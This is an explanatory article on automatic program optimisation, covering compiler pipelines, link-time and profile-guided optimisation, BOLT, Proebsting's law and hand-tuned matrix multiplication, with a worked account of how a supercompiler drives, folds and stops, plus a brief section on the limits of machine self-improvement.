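# Automatic program optimisation, supercompilers and machine self-improvement

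## What an optimising compiler does and what it must leave unchanged

Program optimisation changes a program so that it runs faster, takes up less memory or draws less power. Programmers can do it by hand, but much of it is done automatically by compilers, which translate the code people write into instructions for a processor. Researchers have also built more ambitious optimisers. A supercompiler constructs a new program from a symbolic run of the old one, a superoptimiser searches for the best instruction sequence for a short piece of code, and since about 2023 language models have also rewritten programs to make them faster. Each of these tools takes a program as input and returns another program, so in principle it could work on its own code.

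### From source code to machine code

Source code is the text that a programmer writes, in a language such as C, Go or Python. A processor executes only machine code, a sequence of numerically encoded instructions that each do something very small, such as adding two numbers, comparing them, fetching a value from memory or jumping to another point in the sequence. An interpreter reads the program and carries out each step as it goes, so it has to decode the program again on every run. A compiler translates the program once, usually in advance, into machine code that runs without the compiler.

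Lattner's *LLVM*, an account of the widely used compiler toolkit, divides a traditional compiler into a front end, an optimiser and a back end. The front end parses the source code and checks it for errors. The optimiser tries to make the program run faster, for instance by removing redundant computations. The back end then chooses machine instructions, orders them and assigns values to registers, the processor's small set of very fast storage slots.

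Between the front end and the back end, the compiler holds the program in an intermediate representation, a form that belongs neither to one source language nor to one processor. The arrangement saves a great deal of labour. Ten languages and five processors would need fifty separate compilers, whereas a shared intermediate representation needs ten front ends, five back ends and a single optimiser. LLVM's version looks like a simplified assembly language with an unlimited supply of named temporary values. A C function that returns `a + b` becomes two lines in it:

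```
%tmp1 = add i32 %a, %b
ret i32 %tmp1
```

The marker `i32` stands for a 32-bit integer. The optimiser is a pipeline of passes, each of which reads this representation and writes out a hopefully better version. In LLVM 2.8, an early release, the C compiler Clang ran no passes at its lowest optimisation setting and 67 at its highest.

A compiler is itself a program, and many compilers are written in the language they translate. The standard Go compiler, for example, is written in Go. Such a compiler is called self-hosting because it can compile its own source code, which it treats like any other input file. When a language is new, no compiler for it exists yet, so developers write an initial one in an older language and use it to compile the first self-hosted version. After that, each release can compile the next.

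### Behaviour-preserving rewriting

Whatever an optimiser changes, the program has to go on computing the same thing. Behaviour-preserving rewriting means changing a program so that it runs faster or smaller while giving the same output for every input. A short C example shows how it goes:

```
int seconds(int minutes) { return minutes * 60; }
int timeout(int n)       { return n + seconds(2 * 5); }
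```

The expression `2 * 5` has the same value on every run, so the compiler can calculate it in advance and write `seconds(10)`. This is called constant folding. The compiler then replaces the call to `seconds` with the body of that function, which is called inlining, and `timeout` now returns `n + 10 * 60`. Inlining exposes a constant expression, `10 * 60`, that the first round of folding could not have found, and a second round reduces the result to `n + 600`. The optimised `timeout` does one addition instead of two multiplications, a function call and an addition, and it returns the same result for every `n`.

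Language standards define what counts as the same output. The C++ standard allows any transformation that preserves the program's observable behaviour, which mostly means that the program's actions on its environment must still occur in the specified order. Observable behaviour excludes running time, since otherwise no optimisation would be legal. The main exception is undefined behaviour, for which the standard imposes no requirements. In C, adding 1 to the largest signed integer is undefined, so a compiler may replace the test `x + 1 > x` with "true" for a signed integer `x`, even though on most processors the sum would wrap round to a large negative number and the test would fail. LLVM rewrites `X - X` to 0 for integers, but Lattner warns that such algebraic identities do not necessarily hold for floating-point numbers, where infinity minus infinity is not zero.

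Production compilers contain large collections of these rewrite rules. *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers* (Lopes and Regehr, 2018) gives several examples. The Go compiler turns `x ^ (x ^ y)` into `y`. Here `^` is exclusive-or, and applying it twice with the same value cancels out. GCC turns `(a ^ b) | a` into `a | b`. LLVM's collection at the time was 30,000 lines of C++.

Compilers contain so much code that mistakes get in. Lopes and Regehr say compilers "should never produce the wrong output", but conclude that bugs seem to be a fact of life. The causes they list include obscure corners of the language standards, intermediate representations whose exact meaning nobody has written down, and shortcuts that developers take to keep the compiler itself fast. Small local rewrites are particularly hard to reason about. Csmith, a tool that tests compilers on randomly generated C programs,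 found more bugs in the LLVM file that held these rewrite rules than in any other LLVM file.

A correct rewrite may still fail to help. Lopes and Regehr show a function that stores `-a` in one place and `-b` in another, then returns their sum, using three arithmetic operations. LLVM applied a valid rule that turns `-a + -b` into `-(a + b)`. The rule helps when nothing else uses `-a` and `-b`, but here the program still had to store both, so it needed four operations. LLVM's developers had optimistically assumed that another rewrite would remove any leftover operations. The order of passes causes a similar problem on a larger scale, because each pass can create or destroy opportunities for the others. Lopes and Regehr describe the optimiser's task as a collection of intractable search problems with very little time to solve them. "Optimised" code has therefore gone through a series of usually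 helpful changes, but it is seldom the best code possible.

### Constant factors, growth rates and specifications

Removing a call or an addition yields a constant-factor gain. The program might take about 20% less time, whether the input is small or large. Compilers mostly deliver gains of this kind, and they have accumulated slowly. Proebsting's Law, a half-joking counterpart to Moore's Law, holds that advances in compiler optimisation double the speed of programs every 18 years, or about 4% a year. Lopes and Regehr think that even this likely overstates the progress. They also point out that nobody has a clean long-term test of the law, since that would require using the same machine and benchmark programs throughout. Comparing optimised with "unoptimised" code does not help, because "unoptimised" has no objective meaning.

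On large inputs, a better growth rate saves far more time than a constant-factor speedup. Lattner's chapter contains two C functions that add two non-negative integers, `a` and `b`. The first, `add1`, adds them directly. The second, `add2`, returns `b` if `a` is zero, and otherwise calls itself with `a` one smaller and `b` one larger. If `a` is a million, `add2` calls itself a million times, while `add1` performs one addition. Making each call twice as fast would halve the running time of `add2`, but doubling `a` would still double it. Replacing `add2` with `add1` makes the running time independent of `a`. Both functions return the same result for every pair of inputs, so the replacement preserves behaviour and a compiler is free to make it. But the compiler must first establish that the whole chain of calls amounts to an addition, which it cannot do with a rule that looks at only two or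 three neighbouring instructions.

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, makes a similar distinction between linear improvements, which stay within one complexity class, and fundamental ones, which move to another. His examples, P and NP, are classes of problems rather than algorithms, so the growth rate of the individual algorithm is the more useful measure here. He also cautions that the standard notation for growth rates omits constant factors, which can reverse the ranking in practice. For example, an algorithm that takes *n*² steps is faster than one that takes 100*n* steps until *n* reaches 100, even though its growth rate is worse.

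The remaining way to improve a program is to change its specification, so that it computes something else. Take a chess program that examines every line of play to a fixed depth, scores the final positions and picks the move with the best outcome. Behaviour-preserving rewriting can make it pick the same move sooner, while a new scoring formula makes it pick different moves. We can't use a proof of equivalence to tell whether those moves are better, because the two versions are not equivalent. Someone has to define "better" and measure it, in this case by playing games. Yampolskiy notes that improvement is harder to measure in general-purpose intelligent software, because a gain in one area may come with a loss in another.

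Making a program faster can also change what it does. If the chess program searches until its clock runs out, a faster version searches further ahead and plays differently, even though every line of its search code does what it did before. The gain in depth is small, though. In a plain exhaustive search with thirty legal moves at each turn, searching one turn further takes thirty times the work, so doubling the speed adds only about a fifth of a turn.

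### Amdahl's law

A speed-up in one part of a program carries over to the whole only in proportion to the time that the program spends in that part. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967, and it has a simple formula. Let *p* be the fraction of the running time that goes to the improved part, and let *s* be the factor by which that part becomes faster. The untouched part still takes 1 − *p* of the old time and the improved part now takes *p*/*s*, so

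speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose an optimiser makes 20% of the running time ten times faster. The new running time is 0.8 + 0.02 = 0.82 of the old one, so the speed-up is 1/0.82, or about 1.22. Making that part infinitely fast would raise the speed-up only to 1/0.8 = 1.25. A second tenfold improvement to the same code would make the program about 2% faster.

The choice of which routine to optimise often matters more than the size of the improvement. A program that spends three seconds in one routine and one second in another takes four seconds. Doubling the speed of the longer routine cuts the total to 2.5 seconds, a speed-up of 1.6. Making the shorter routine five times faster cuts it only to 3.2 seconds, a speed-up of 1.25.

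The formula holds for a fixed workload, and *p* can change with the size of the input. For example, a program might take ten seconds, spending eight in code whose running time grows in proportion to the input and two in a routine whose running time grows with the square of the input. On an input ten times larger, the first part takes 80 seconds and the routine takes 200. The routine's share of the running time rises from 20% to 71%, and the maximum speedup from improving it rises from a factor of 1.25 to a factor of 3.5. Growth-rate improvements therefore become more valuable as workloads grow, while the value of a constant-factor improvement depends on how much of the running time is spent in the code it speeds up.

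### Systems that optimise themselves

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that a machine better than any person at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* considers a narrower case, in which AI systems can already do all of AI research and development and the hardware stays fixed. It concludes that progress in software alone could plausibly still make AI advance faster and faster, although bottlenecks would slow the process. Existing systems cannot yet do all of that work. Der Spiegel (2026), in a report on researchers who want AI to experiment with its own program code, wrote that no AI could yet create a complete, improved copy of itself. Compilers and more ambitious program optimisers have a much longer record, which includes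 measurements of how much one program can gain when another rewrites it.

Strong self-modification means that a system changes its own software to become better at making further improvements, not only faster at the same function. The term follows Yampolskiy's classification, whose lowest level is self-modification that improves nothing, such as a computer virus rewriting its own code to escape detection. Weak self-improvement tunes a system within a basically fixed algorithm, as when an evolutionary program adjusts its parameters against a set measure of fitness; the easy gains come early, and later ones are smaller and rarer. Strong, or recursive, self-improvement requires that the system "gets better at getting better", with each version more capable than the last of improving its successor. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working example.

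The definition excludes much that people might loosely call self-improvement. Yampolskiy argues that buying more memory makes a system run better without making it better at improving itself, whereas a system that engineers a faster kind of memory might qualify. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) says a compiler that optimises its own code "speeds itself up once" and then makes no further improvements.

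Even a system that meets the definition need not improve without limit. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose argument Yampolskiy summarises, argues by induction that if every AI can build a slightly more capable one, enough generations lead to superintelligence. The proof depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next generation. A system that gains 10% in every round reaches about 117 times its starting level after fifty rounds. If each gain is only half the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the system levels off at about 1.21 times its starting level.

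## Whole-program optimisation in production compilers

A large program can consist of thousands of source files. A traditional compiler translates each one separately into an object file, which holds machine code with gaps wherever the code refers to something in another file. A second program, the linker, joins the object files, fills in the missing addresses and writes the executable file, or binary. Compiling files separately saves time during development because a programmer who changes one file needs to recompile only that file. The drawback is that the optimiser works on one file at a time. Whole-program optimisation works across all of a program's functions and files at once.

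### What the compiler gains

Suppose the functions `seconds` and `timeout` from the earlier example are in different files. When the compiler translates the file with `timeout`, it has only the name and argument types of `seconds`, so it has to leave the call in place and cannot reduce `timeout` to `n + 600`. With both files available, it can inline the call and fold the constants as before.

To optimise across a whole program, the compiler builds a call graph, which has a node for each function and an arrow from each function to every function it calls. If no path leads from the program's starting point to a function, that function can never run and the compiler can delete it. A compiler that works file by file has to keep any function that another file might call. The call graph also shows which functions have a single caller. The compiler can inline such a function and delete the original,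 so the program doesn't grow.

Indirect calls leave gaps in the graph because the function to be called is determined only when the program runs. For example, a drawing program may call `shape.area()`, where the type of `shape` determines which of several functions runs. A compiler that processes one file at a time must allow for types defined in other files. If the complete program contains only one type of shape, a whole-program compiler can replace the indirect call with a direct one and then inline it.

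Alias analysis asks whether two pointers, which are variables that hold memory addresses, can refer to the same piece of memory. This C function multiplies every number in an array by the number stored at address `k`:

```
void scale(float *a, float *k, int n) {
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) a[i] = a[i] * *k;
}
```

If `k` points to an element of the array `a`, the loop changes its own multiplier partway through. Unless the compiler can rule this out, it must fetch the multiplier from memory at every step or add a check before the loop. A whole-program compiler can look at every call to `scale`. If `k` points outside `a` in all of them, the compiler can fetch the multiplier once, before the loop.

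### Link-time optimisation and ThinLTO

Link-time optimisation (LTO) postpones most of the work until all the files are available. The compiler stores its intermediate representation in the object files. At link time, the optimiser merges the stored representations into one module, runs its passes over it and generates machine code. The result is an ordinary executable, with calls inlined across files and unused functions removed. The merged module of a large program can take up a lot of memory, and the optimiser has to process the whole module again after a change to a single file.

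ThinLTO, LLVM's scalable form of link-time optimisation, uses summaries of each file to optimise across files without merging all their code. While compiling a file, the compiler adds a short summary that lists the file's functions, their sizes and the functions they call. At link time, a quick step combines the summaries into an index of the whole program and decides which functions each file should import from others. The compiler then optimises the files in parallel, giving each one copies of the functions it imports. After a small change, it can reuse earlier results for any file whose code and imports have not changed. ThinLTO is faster than merging the code but allows less analysis, since a summary contains less information than the code.

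### Profile-guided optimisation

Even with every file available, the compiler has to guess which parts of the program will run most often. Profile-guided optimisation (PGO), also known as feedback-driven optimisation, gives it measurements to use instead. In its classic form, developers build a version of the program with counters in it, run it on typical inputs and then compile the program again using the counts. The compiler uses them to inline the busiest calls and to place the code for each branch's usual outcome directly after the branch. If an indirect call nearly always goes to the same function, the compiler can insert a test for that function followed by a direct call, and keep the indirect call for other cases.

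Future runs may differ from the profiled ones, so the compiler can use a profile only to choose between versions that are all correct. If users' inputs differ from the training inputs, the program still gives the right results but may run more slowly than it could have.

The counters slow a program down a lot, which often makes them impractical on live servers. The alternative is sampling, in which the processor records at intervals what it is executing. Recent Intel processors, for example, record the last 32 branches taken. Sampling adds almost no overhead, but the samples refer to machine instructions, and the compiler has to map them back to its intermediate representation. *BOLT* (Panchenko, Auler and colleagues, 2018) cites a measurement in the GCC compiler in which the mapped profile was 84.1% accurate, or 92.9% after improvements.

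A profile can lose information when its samples are mapped back to source code. Suppose a function `foo` does one thing for positive numbers and another for negative ones. One caller always passes positive numbers, another always passes negative ones, and the compiler has inlined `foo` into both. The branch always goes the same way within each copy, but mapping the samples to the single branch in the source code combines them and gives each outcome a 50% chance. The compiler then can't tell how to order the code in each copy.

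### Rearranging the finished program: BOLT and Propeller

BOLT, a tool built at Facebook on top of LLVM, avoids this problem by working on the executable after linking. It takes the executable and a sampled profile and writes a new executable. It first locates the functions and translates their machine code back into a readable form. It then divides each function into basic blocks, which are runs of instructions that the processor always executes from start to finish, and works out which block can follow which. Sixteen passes transform the result. BOLT leaves any function it can't fully reconstruct unchanged.

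The two most effective passes change only the code's layout. One puts the blocks of each function in the order they usually run and moves rarely used blocks elsewhere. The other places functions close together if they often call each other. Layout matters because a processor keeps recently used instructions in a small, fast memory called the instruction cache. When unused code lies between pieces of frequently used code, it takes up cache space and the processor waits for main memory more often.

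Google's Propeller is designed to achieve the same effect without disassembling the executable. It uses a profile of the running program to find a better order for the basic blocks. The compiler then regenerates machine code for the files that contain frequently executed code, and the linker arranges the blocks in the new order.

Panchenko and colleagues tested BOLT on five programs in Facebook's data centres, including HHVM, which runs the PHP code behind the company's web pages. The average speed-up was 5.4%, and the largest was 8.0%, for HHVM. GCC had compiled all five, with functions already ordered by profile, but only HHVM had link-time optimisation and none had full PGO, which might have achieved part of the gain without BOLT. HHVM contains 148.2 MB of machine code, and BOLT packed most of the frequently used part into about 4 MB, which reduced instruction-cache misses by 18%.

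The tests on compilers had stronger baselines. The researchers built Clang with PGO and LTO, recorded a profile while it compiled GCC, and measured how long it took to compile Clang. BOLT made this build of Clang 15.0% faster. It made GCC 7.45% faster than a build with PGO alone, as build errors had prevented the use of LTO. The largest gains in the compiler tests were 20.4% over builds that already had these optimisations and 52.1% over builds without them.

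The new Clang runs faster mainly because its code is in a better order. Compared with the PGO and LTO build, it executed only 0.7% fewer instructions but took 44.3% fewer branches. It produces the same machine code as before, so the programs it compiles run no faster.

### Compilers that require the whole program

Some research compilers go further and accept only complete programs. MLton compiles Standard ML, a functional language in which programmers often write generic functions that work on many types of data. MLton makes a separate copy of a generic function for each type the program uses it with, so a copy for integers can handle them directly in registers. It also works out which functions each indirect call could invoke. Stalin compiles Scheme, which normally checks types while the program runs. It analyses the whole program to find which types can occur at each point, then removes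 checks that can never fail.

Both compilers require that no code be added after compilation, so they don't suit programs that load plug-ins or other new code while running. Programmers also lose the convenience of recompiling one file at a time. Few large software projects would accept these restrictions.

### Why the gains are modest

Even with LTO, some code is still compiled separately. Programs call operating-system libraries and other components that exist only as machine code, and they use shared libraries that the system loads when the program starts. At each of these boundaries, the compiler has to assume that outside code might do anything the language allows.

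Compilers often cannot tell whether two references point to the same memory, and no analysis can settle this for every program. Loops have a related problem, because one iteration may use memory that another writes. *AI Coding Agents Need Better Compiler Remarks* (Deo, Campanoni and McMichen, 2026) used 151 test loops to study vectorisation, which means processing several array elements with one instruction. When Clang did not vectorise a loop, it sometimes reported only "unsafe dependent memory operations in loop". The researchers wrote more precise explanations by hand, naming the two conflicting accesses and suggesting a fix. They gave these to a small language model that could edit the source code. For one kind of conflict, at one setting of the model, the share of attempts that produced a vectorised loop rose by 45 percentage points. Often a small source change that Clang had not made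 itself was enough.

Some languages, such as Rust, give the compiler more information to use in optimisation. Rust's rules exclude many kinds of aliasing, but a reply on Regehr's blog, where Lopes and Regehr announced their paper, described LLVM's optimiser as "basically oblivious" to this information. Later versions of the Rust compiler pass some of it to LLVM.

The order of passes matters for whole programs as it does for single functions. BOLT runs two passes twice, one that merges identical functions and one that makes small local improvements. One response to this problem is equality saturation, which applies rewrite rules in all orders at once.

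Compile time limits how much optimisation a production compiler can do. Developers rebuild large programs many times a day, so a slow analysis has to justify the time it takes. A reader of Regehr's blog asked how much better compilers could do with ten times as much time, since a project might be willing to spend an extra day making a release 1% faster. The reply was that nobody really knows, but it mentioned the Stalin compiler as one that tries "really, really hard".

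Compilers mostly can't change data layout either. C requires a record's fields to stay in the order the programmer declared them, and other code may depend on their exact positions. Suppose a program stores a million 64-byte records and adds up one 8-byte field from each. On a processor that fetches memory in 64-byte blocks, seven-eighths of every fetch is wasted. Storing that field in its own array would avoid the waste, but a C compiler can rarely prove the change is safe. MLton has more freedom because Standard ML programs can't inspect memory addresses.

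Large server programs spread their running time over so many functions that, by Amdahl's law, speeding up any one of them makes little difference. This helps explain why changing the layout of the entire program can still make it faster after other optimisations.

### Proebsting's law

Todd Proebsting proposed his law in 1998 and gave a simple way to check it, which is to run some programs with and without compiler optimisation and compare the times. If optimised programs are four times faster and compiler research has been going on for 36 years, speed has doubled twice, or once every 18 years. According to *On Proebsting's Law* (Scott, 2001), the numbers 4 and 36 were picked to produce a figure that resembled the 18 months of Moore's law.

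Scott ran the experiment on a 600 MHz Alpha workstation with SPEC95, a standard set of benchmark programs. He took the optimised results from the manufacturer's published figures and measured the unoptimised ones himself. With optimisation, the integer programs, which included a compiler and a Go-playing program, ran 3.3 times faster on average. The floating-point programs, mostly scientific calculations, ran 8.1 times faster. Scott dates the start of compiler research to 1955, 45 years earlier, so speed doubled about every 26 years for the integer programs and about every 15 years for the floating-point programs.

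Both ratios are rough. The manufacturer's compiler still made some improvements with optimisation switched off, which would make the integer ratio too low. For the floating-point programs, Scott measured the unoptimised versions with a different compiler, GNU Fortran, so part of the 8.1 may reflect the difference between the two compilers. Each ratio compares two settings in a single period, so neither measures progress over time.

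A blog post with the same title, *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), compares LLVM 2.7 from 2010 with LLVM 11 from 2020 by using both to compile meshoptimizer, a C++ library for processing 3D models, on the same machine. The test combined all 8,500 lines into a single file, so both compilers had the entire library available. Most of the algorithms ran 10–15% faster with the newer compiler. A few improved by about 25%, and two of the twelve became 4–5% slower. Proebsting's law predicts a 50% speed-up over the period. Compiling with optimisation took 2.2 times as long with LLVM 11.

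The author suggested changing the law's 18 years to 50, and warned that the test was unscientific. It covered one library, which programmers had already tuned by hand, leaving less for a compiler to improve. Still, LLVM 11 could automatically vectorise none of four simple array-processing loops that programmers had vectorised by hand, and GCC 10 could vectorise only one.

Proebsting concluded that researchers might do better to work on programmers' productivity. The computer scientist Bill Pugh, whom Scott cites, replied that nobody would give up a speed-up of 3.3 and that optimisation also makes programmers more productive, because it lets them use high-level language features without slowing their programs down. Some of the benefit of better compilers is therefore code that is easier to write, and compiling the same old program twice doesn't measure that benefit.

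### How far hand tuning can go

Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) argue in *There's plenty of room at the Top* that programs can still be made much faster, despite the slow progress of compilers. Their best-known example is a short Python program that multiplies two matrices. According to Mytton's *Paper notes* on the article, rewriting it in C made it 47 times faster, and further tuning made it 62,806 times faster than the original.

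Leiserson's MIT lecture *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication* (2018) gives the running time for each stage of an earlier version, in which the final program was 53,292 times faster than the first. The programs multiplied 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on a cloud server with 18 processor cores.

| Stage | Time (seconds) | Gain over previous stage | Could a compiler find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | – | – |
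| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 | Largely, by compiling the Python |
| C, without optimisation | 1,156 | 2.1 | Largely, by compiling the Python |
| Loops in a different order | 178 | 6.5 | Yes, for loops this simple |
| Compiler optimisation switched on | 54.6 | 3.3 | Yes, Clang did it |
| Work shared among 18 cores | 3.04 | 18 | Yes, for loops this simple |
| Tiling | 1.79 | 1.7 | Yes, with trial runs to choose the tile size |
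| Recursive division of the matrices | 1.30 | 1.4 | Unlikely |
| Automatic vectorisation | 0.70 | 1.9 | Yes, Clang did it with permission |
| Hand-written vector code | 0.39 | 1.8 | Unlikely |

Moving from Python to C mainly removes the overhead of the interpreter, and a Python compiler can remove much of the same overhead. PyPy translates frequently executed parts of a Python program into machine code while the program runs. In Thoma's timings of plain Python matrix multiplication, PyPy cut the running time from 1,884 seconds to 158. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) found PyPy much faster than the standard interpreter but slower than C code compiled by GCC.

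Changing the loop order helps because C stores a matrix one row after another. The original inner loop moved down a column of the second matrix, so each step jumped 4,096 elements ahead in memory. The new inner loop moves along rows and uses neighbouring elements. Each entry of the result is still the sum of the same products in the same order, so a compiler is allowed to make the change if it can prove the matrices don't overlap.

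The multiplication also splits easily among cores, since each can compute different rows of the result. But a compiler would have to choose the right loop to divide. The multiplication took 3.18 seconds with the outer loop split and 532 seconds with the inner loop split, almost ten times as long as on a single core.

Tiling computes the result in square blocks to reuse data already in the cache. Computing one row of 4,096 entries takes about 16.8 million memory accesses, while computing a 64-by-64 block, which has the same number of entries, takes only about 528,000. Compilers can tile simple loops, but Leiserson found the best tile size by experiment. The recursive version repeatedly splits the matrices into quarters to suit caches of every size. It took 94 seconds at first, and became faster than the tiled version only after he stopped the splitting at small blocks.

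Leiserson had to set two options for automatic vectorisation. One let Clang use all the instructions of that processor, and the other let it treat floating-point numbers as if they obeyed the ordinary rules of algebra. The second option relaxes the program's specification, since results can be rounded differently. In the last stage, he wrote vector instructions by hand and rearranged the data in memory.

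The two stages that Clang carried out itself give a combined speedup of about 6 times, while all the stages that the table marks as within a compiler's reach give about 22,000 times. The gap suggests that much of the speedup compilers miss is lost because they can't establish that a change is safe or worthwhile. Matrix multiplication is an unusually easy case, though, with three short loops, arrays of known size and almost no dependence between steps. Leiserson told his students not to expect gains of this size in general, and *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* predicts that future gains from software, algorithms and hardware design will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns.

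Every version in this example, up to the hand-written one, performs the same 137 billion or so arithmetic operations, so the whole gain is a constant factor. The fastest version ran at 42% of the machine's theoretical peak, so further tuning of the same algorithm could have made it at most 2.4 times faster on that hardware.

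## How a supercompiler works, step by step

A supercompiler runs a program symbolically, leaving the inputs unknown, and records every kind of state the run can reach. It then writes a new program from that record to replace the old one. An ordinary compiler instead improves the program through a long series of small rewrites, and the result depends on their order.

Valentin Turchin, a Soviet physicist who moved into computer science in the 1960s, invented the method. He also designed Refal, a programming language for manipulating symbolic expressions. He began work on the supercompiler in Moscow in the early 1970s and continued it in New York after KGB persecution forced him to emigrate in 1977. The standard account is his *The Concept of a Supercompiler* (1986). The name refers to a program that supervises the running of another program and compiles a new one based on how the first one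 runs. Turchin contrasted this with systems that transform a program one rule at a time, some of which had hundreds of rules and no clear way to choose the next one. A supercompiler largely avoids that choice because it always follows the computation forwards, and the hard decision is when to stop.

### A small language

Turchin built his supercompiler for Refal, but many later accounts use a small functional language, in which a program consists only of function definitions. Glück and Sørensen's *A Roadmap to Metacomputation by Supercompilation* sets out the whole algorithm for such a language. The language is first-order, which means that functions can take data as arguments but not other functions.

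The examples here use lists. The empty list is `[]`, and `x : xs` is a list with first element `x` and remaining elements `xs`, so `[1, 2]` is short for `1 : 2 : []`. The symbols `[]` and `:` are constructors, which build data and do no computing of their own. This function joins two lists:

```
append([], ys)     = ys
append(x : xs, ys) = x : append(xs, ys)
```

To evaluate a call, the computer checks whether the first argument is empty, which is called a pattern match, and uses the matching line of the definition. The language evaluates calls from the outside in, so it computes an argument only when the outer function needs it, and only as far as needed.

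### Driving

An expression with variables in it, such as `append(xs, ys)`, stands for a whole set of possible states, and supercompiler authors call it a configuration. Driving is the symbolic execution of a configuration. At each step, the supercompiler finds the call that the real program would evaluate next and does one of the following:

- If the configuration already contains enough information to choose a line of the definition, driving replaces the call with the right-hand side of that line.
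- If the choice depends on an unknown variable, driving creates a branch for each pattern. Within a branch, it substitutes the pattern for the variable everywhere in the configuration.
- If the configuration begins with a constructor, that part of the output is settled, and driving continues separately on each of the constructor's arguments.

A branch ends when only a variable or a finished piece of data remains. The branches form a tree of configurations, called the process tree, which covers every run the program could make. For most programs with loops, driving alone would make this tree infinite.

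### Joining three lists

The expression `append(append(xs, ys), zs)` joins three lists. The inner call builds a list containing the elements of `xs` and `ys`, and the outer call takes that list apart again to put `zs` at the end. Driving produces this tree:

```
1  append(append(xs, ys), zs)
   |
   |-- xs = []      : 2  append(ys, zs)
   |                     |-- ys = []      : zs
   |                     |-- ys = y : ys' : y : append(ys', zs)
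   |                                            (back to 2)
   |
   |-- xs = x : xs' : 3  append(x : append(xs', ys), zs)
                         |
                         x : append(append(xs', ys), zs)
                                  (back to 1)
```

The outer `append` branches on whether its first argument is empty, so the program has to start on the inner call, which branches on `xs`. If `xs` is empty, the inner call returns `ys`, leaving `append(ys, zs)`. If `xs` has a first element `x` and a remainder `xs'`, the inner call produces `x` and leaves the rest of its result unevaluated. The outer call can then output `x`, leaving `append(append(xs', ys), zs)`, which is the starting configuration with `xs'` in place of `xs`.

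Driving this configuration again would only repeat the tree, so the supercompiler closes the branch with an arrow back to the start. This step is called folding. The branch for `ys` folds back to configuration 2 in the same way, and the tree becomes a finite graph.

The supercompiler can now read the residual program, its output, off the graph. Each configuration that an arrow points back to becomes a function, with its variables as parameters, and each branch becomes a line of the definition:

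```
f([], ys, zs)     = g(ys, zs)
f(x : xs, ys, zs) = x : f(xs, ys, zs)

g([], zs)     = zs
g(y : ys, zs) = y : g(ys, zs)
```

The call `f(xs, ys, zs)` gives the same result as the original expression without building the intermediate list. Suppose `xs` and `ys` have 1,000 elements each. In the original, the inner `append` performs 1,001 pattern matches, one for each element of `xs` and one for the empty list at the end. The outer `append` goes through 2,000 elements and performs 2,001 matches, for a total of 3,002. In the residual program, `f` and `g` perform 1,001 each, for a total of 2,002. The original also creates 3,000 list cells, 1,000 of them temporary, while the residual program creates 2,000. The length of `zs` makes no difference, since both programs attach it unchanged.

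For lists of any length, *Positive Supercompilation for a Higher-Order Call-by-Value Language* (Jonsson and Nordlander, 2010) gives the work as 2|*xs*| + |*ys*| before the transformation and |*xs*| + |*ys*| after it, where |*xs*| is the length of `xs`. The transformation therefore reduces the work by a constant factor of at most two, and by close to two when `ys` is short.

### The whistle

Folding worked because the run came back to a configuration it had already been in, apart from the names of the variables. Many programs never do. This function reverses a list by moving its elements one at a time onto a second list, the accumulator:

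```
reverse([], acc)     = acc
reverse(x : xs, acc) = reverse(xs, x : acc)
```

A program calls it as `reverse(xs, [])`, with an empty accumulator. If `a`, `b` and `c` stand for the unknown elements, driving goes through these configurations:

```
reverse(xs, [])
reverse(xs', [a])
reverse(xs'', [b, a])
reverse(xs''', [c, b, a])
...
```

The accumulator grows at every step, so no configuration is a renaming of an earlier one and the supercompiler could go on forever. It needs a test, called the whistle, that stops driving when the configurations seem to be growing without end.

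Glück and Sørensen's whistle compares each new configuration with its ancestors in the tree, using a relation called homeomorphic embedding. An expression *s* is embedded in an expression *t*, written *s* ⊴ *t*, if at least one of these rules applies:

- **Variable:** *s* and *t* are both variables.
- **Diving:** *t* has the form *h*(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ), and *s* ⊴ *t*ᵢ for at least one of its arguments.
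- **Coupling:** *s* has the form *h*(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ), *t* has the form *h*(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ) with the same symbol *h*, and *s*ᵢ ⊴ *t*ᵢ for every *i*.

Here *h* can be a function, a constructor or a conditional. Informally, *s* is embedded in *t* if deleting parts of *t* leaves *s*, treating all variables as the same. For example, `c(b)` is embedded in `c(a(b))`, because deleting `a` leaves `c(b)`. But `a(c(b))` is not embedded in `c(a(b))`, because deleting symbols cannot change their order.

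The whistle blows when an ancestor is embedded in the new configuration, which happens after one step of `reverse`. The configurations `reverse(xs, [])` and `reverse(xs', a : [])` have the same outer function, so the coupling rule compares their arguments in pairs. Under the variable rule, `xs` is embedded in `xs'`. Under the diving rule, `[]` is embedded in `a : []` because the empty list occurs inside it.

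Kruskal's tree theorem guarantees that the whistle will eventually blow on any endless branch. Under this theorem, every infinite sequence of expressions built from a finite set of symbols contains an expression that is embedded in a later one. Driving keeps the set of symbols finite because it uses only the functions and constructors that appear in the program and the starting expression. It may introduce any number of new variables, but embedding treats all variables alike.

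The natural numbers are a simple case of the theorem. If zero is written as `Z`, one as `S(Z)`, two as `S(S(Z))` and so on, one number is embedded in another exactly when it is less than or equal to it. A sequence in which no number is embedded in a later one must therefore decrease at every step, and natural numbers cannot decrease forever. Kruskal's theorem extends this result to expressions that branch.

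The theorem does not guarantee that a branch is endless whenever the whistle blows. The append example contains a false alarm: configuration 1, `append(append(xs, ys), zs)`, is embedded in configuration 3, `append(x : append(xs', ys), zs)`, although the run is one step away from a fold. Jonsson and Nordlander trace a variant that works on arguments before outer calls and stops at this point. It has to break the expression up and handle the inner and outer calls separately, so its residual program still builds the intermediate list and its complexity is still 2|*xs*| + |*ys*|.

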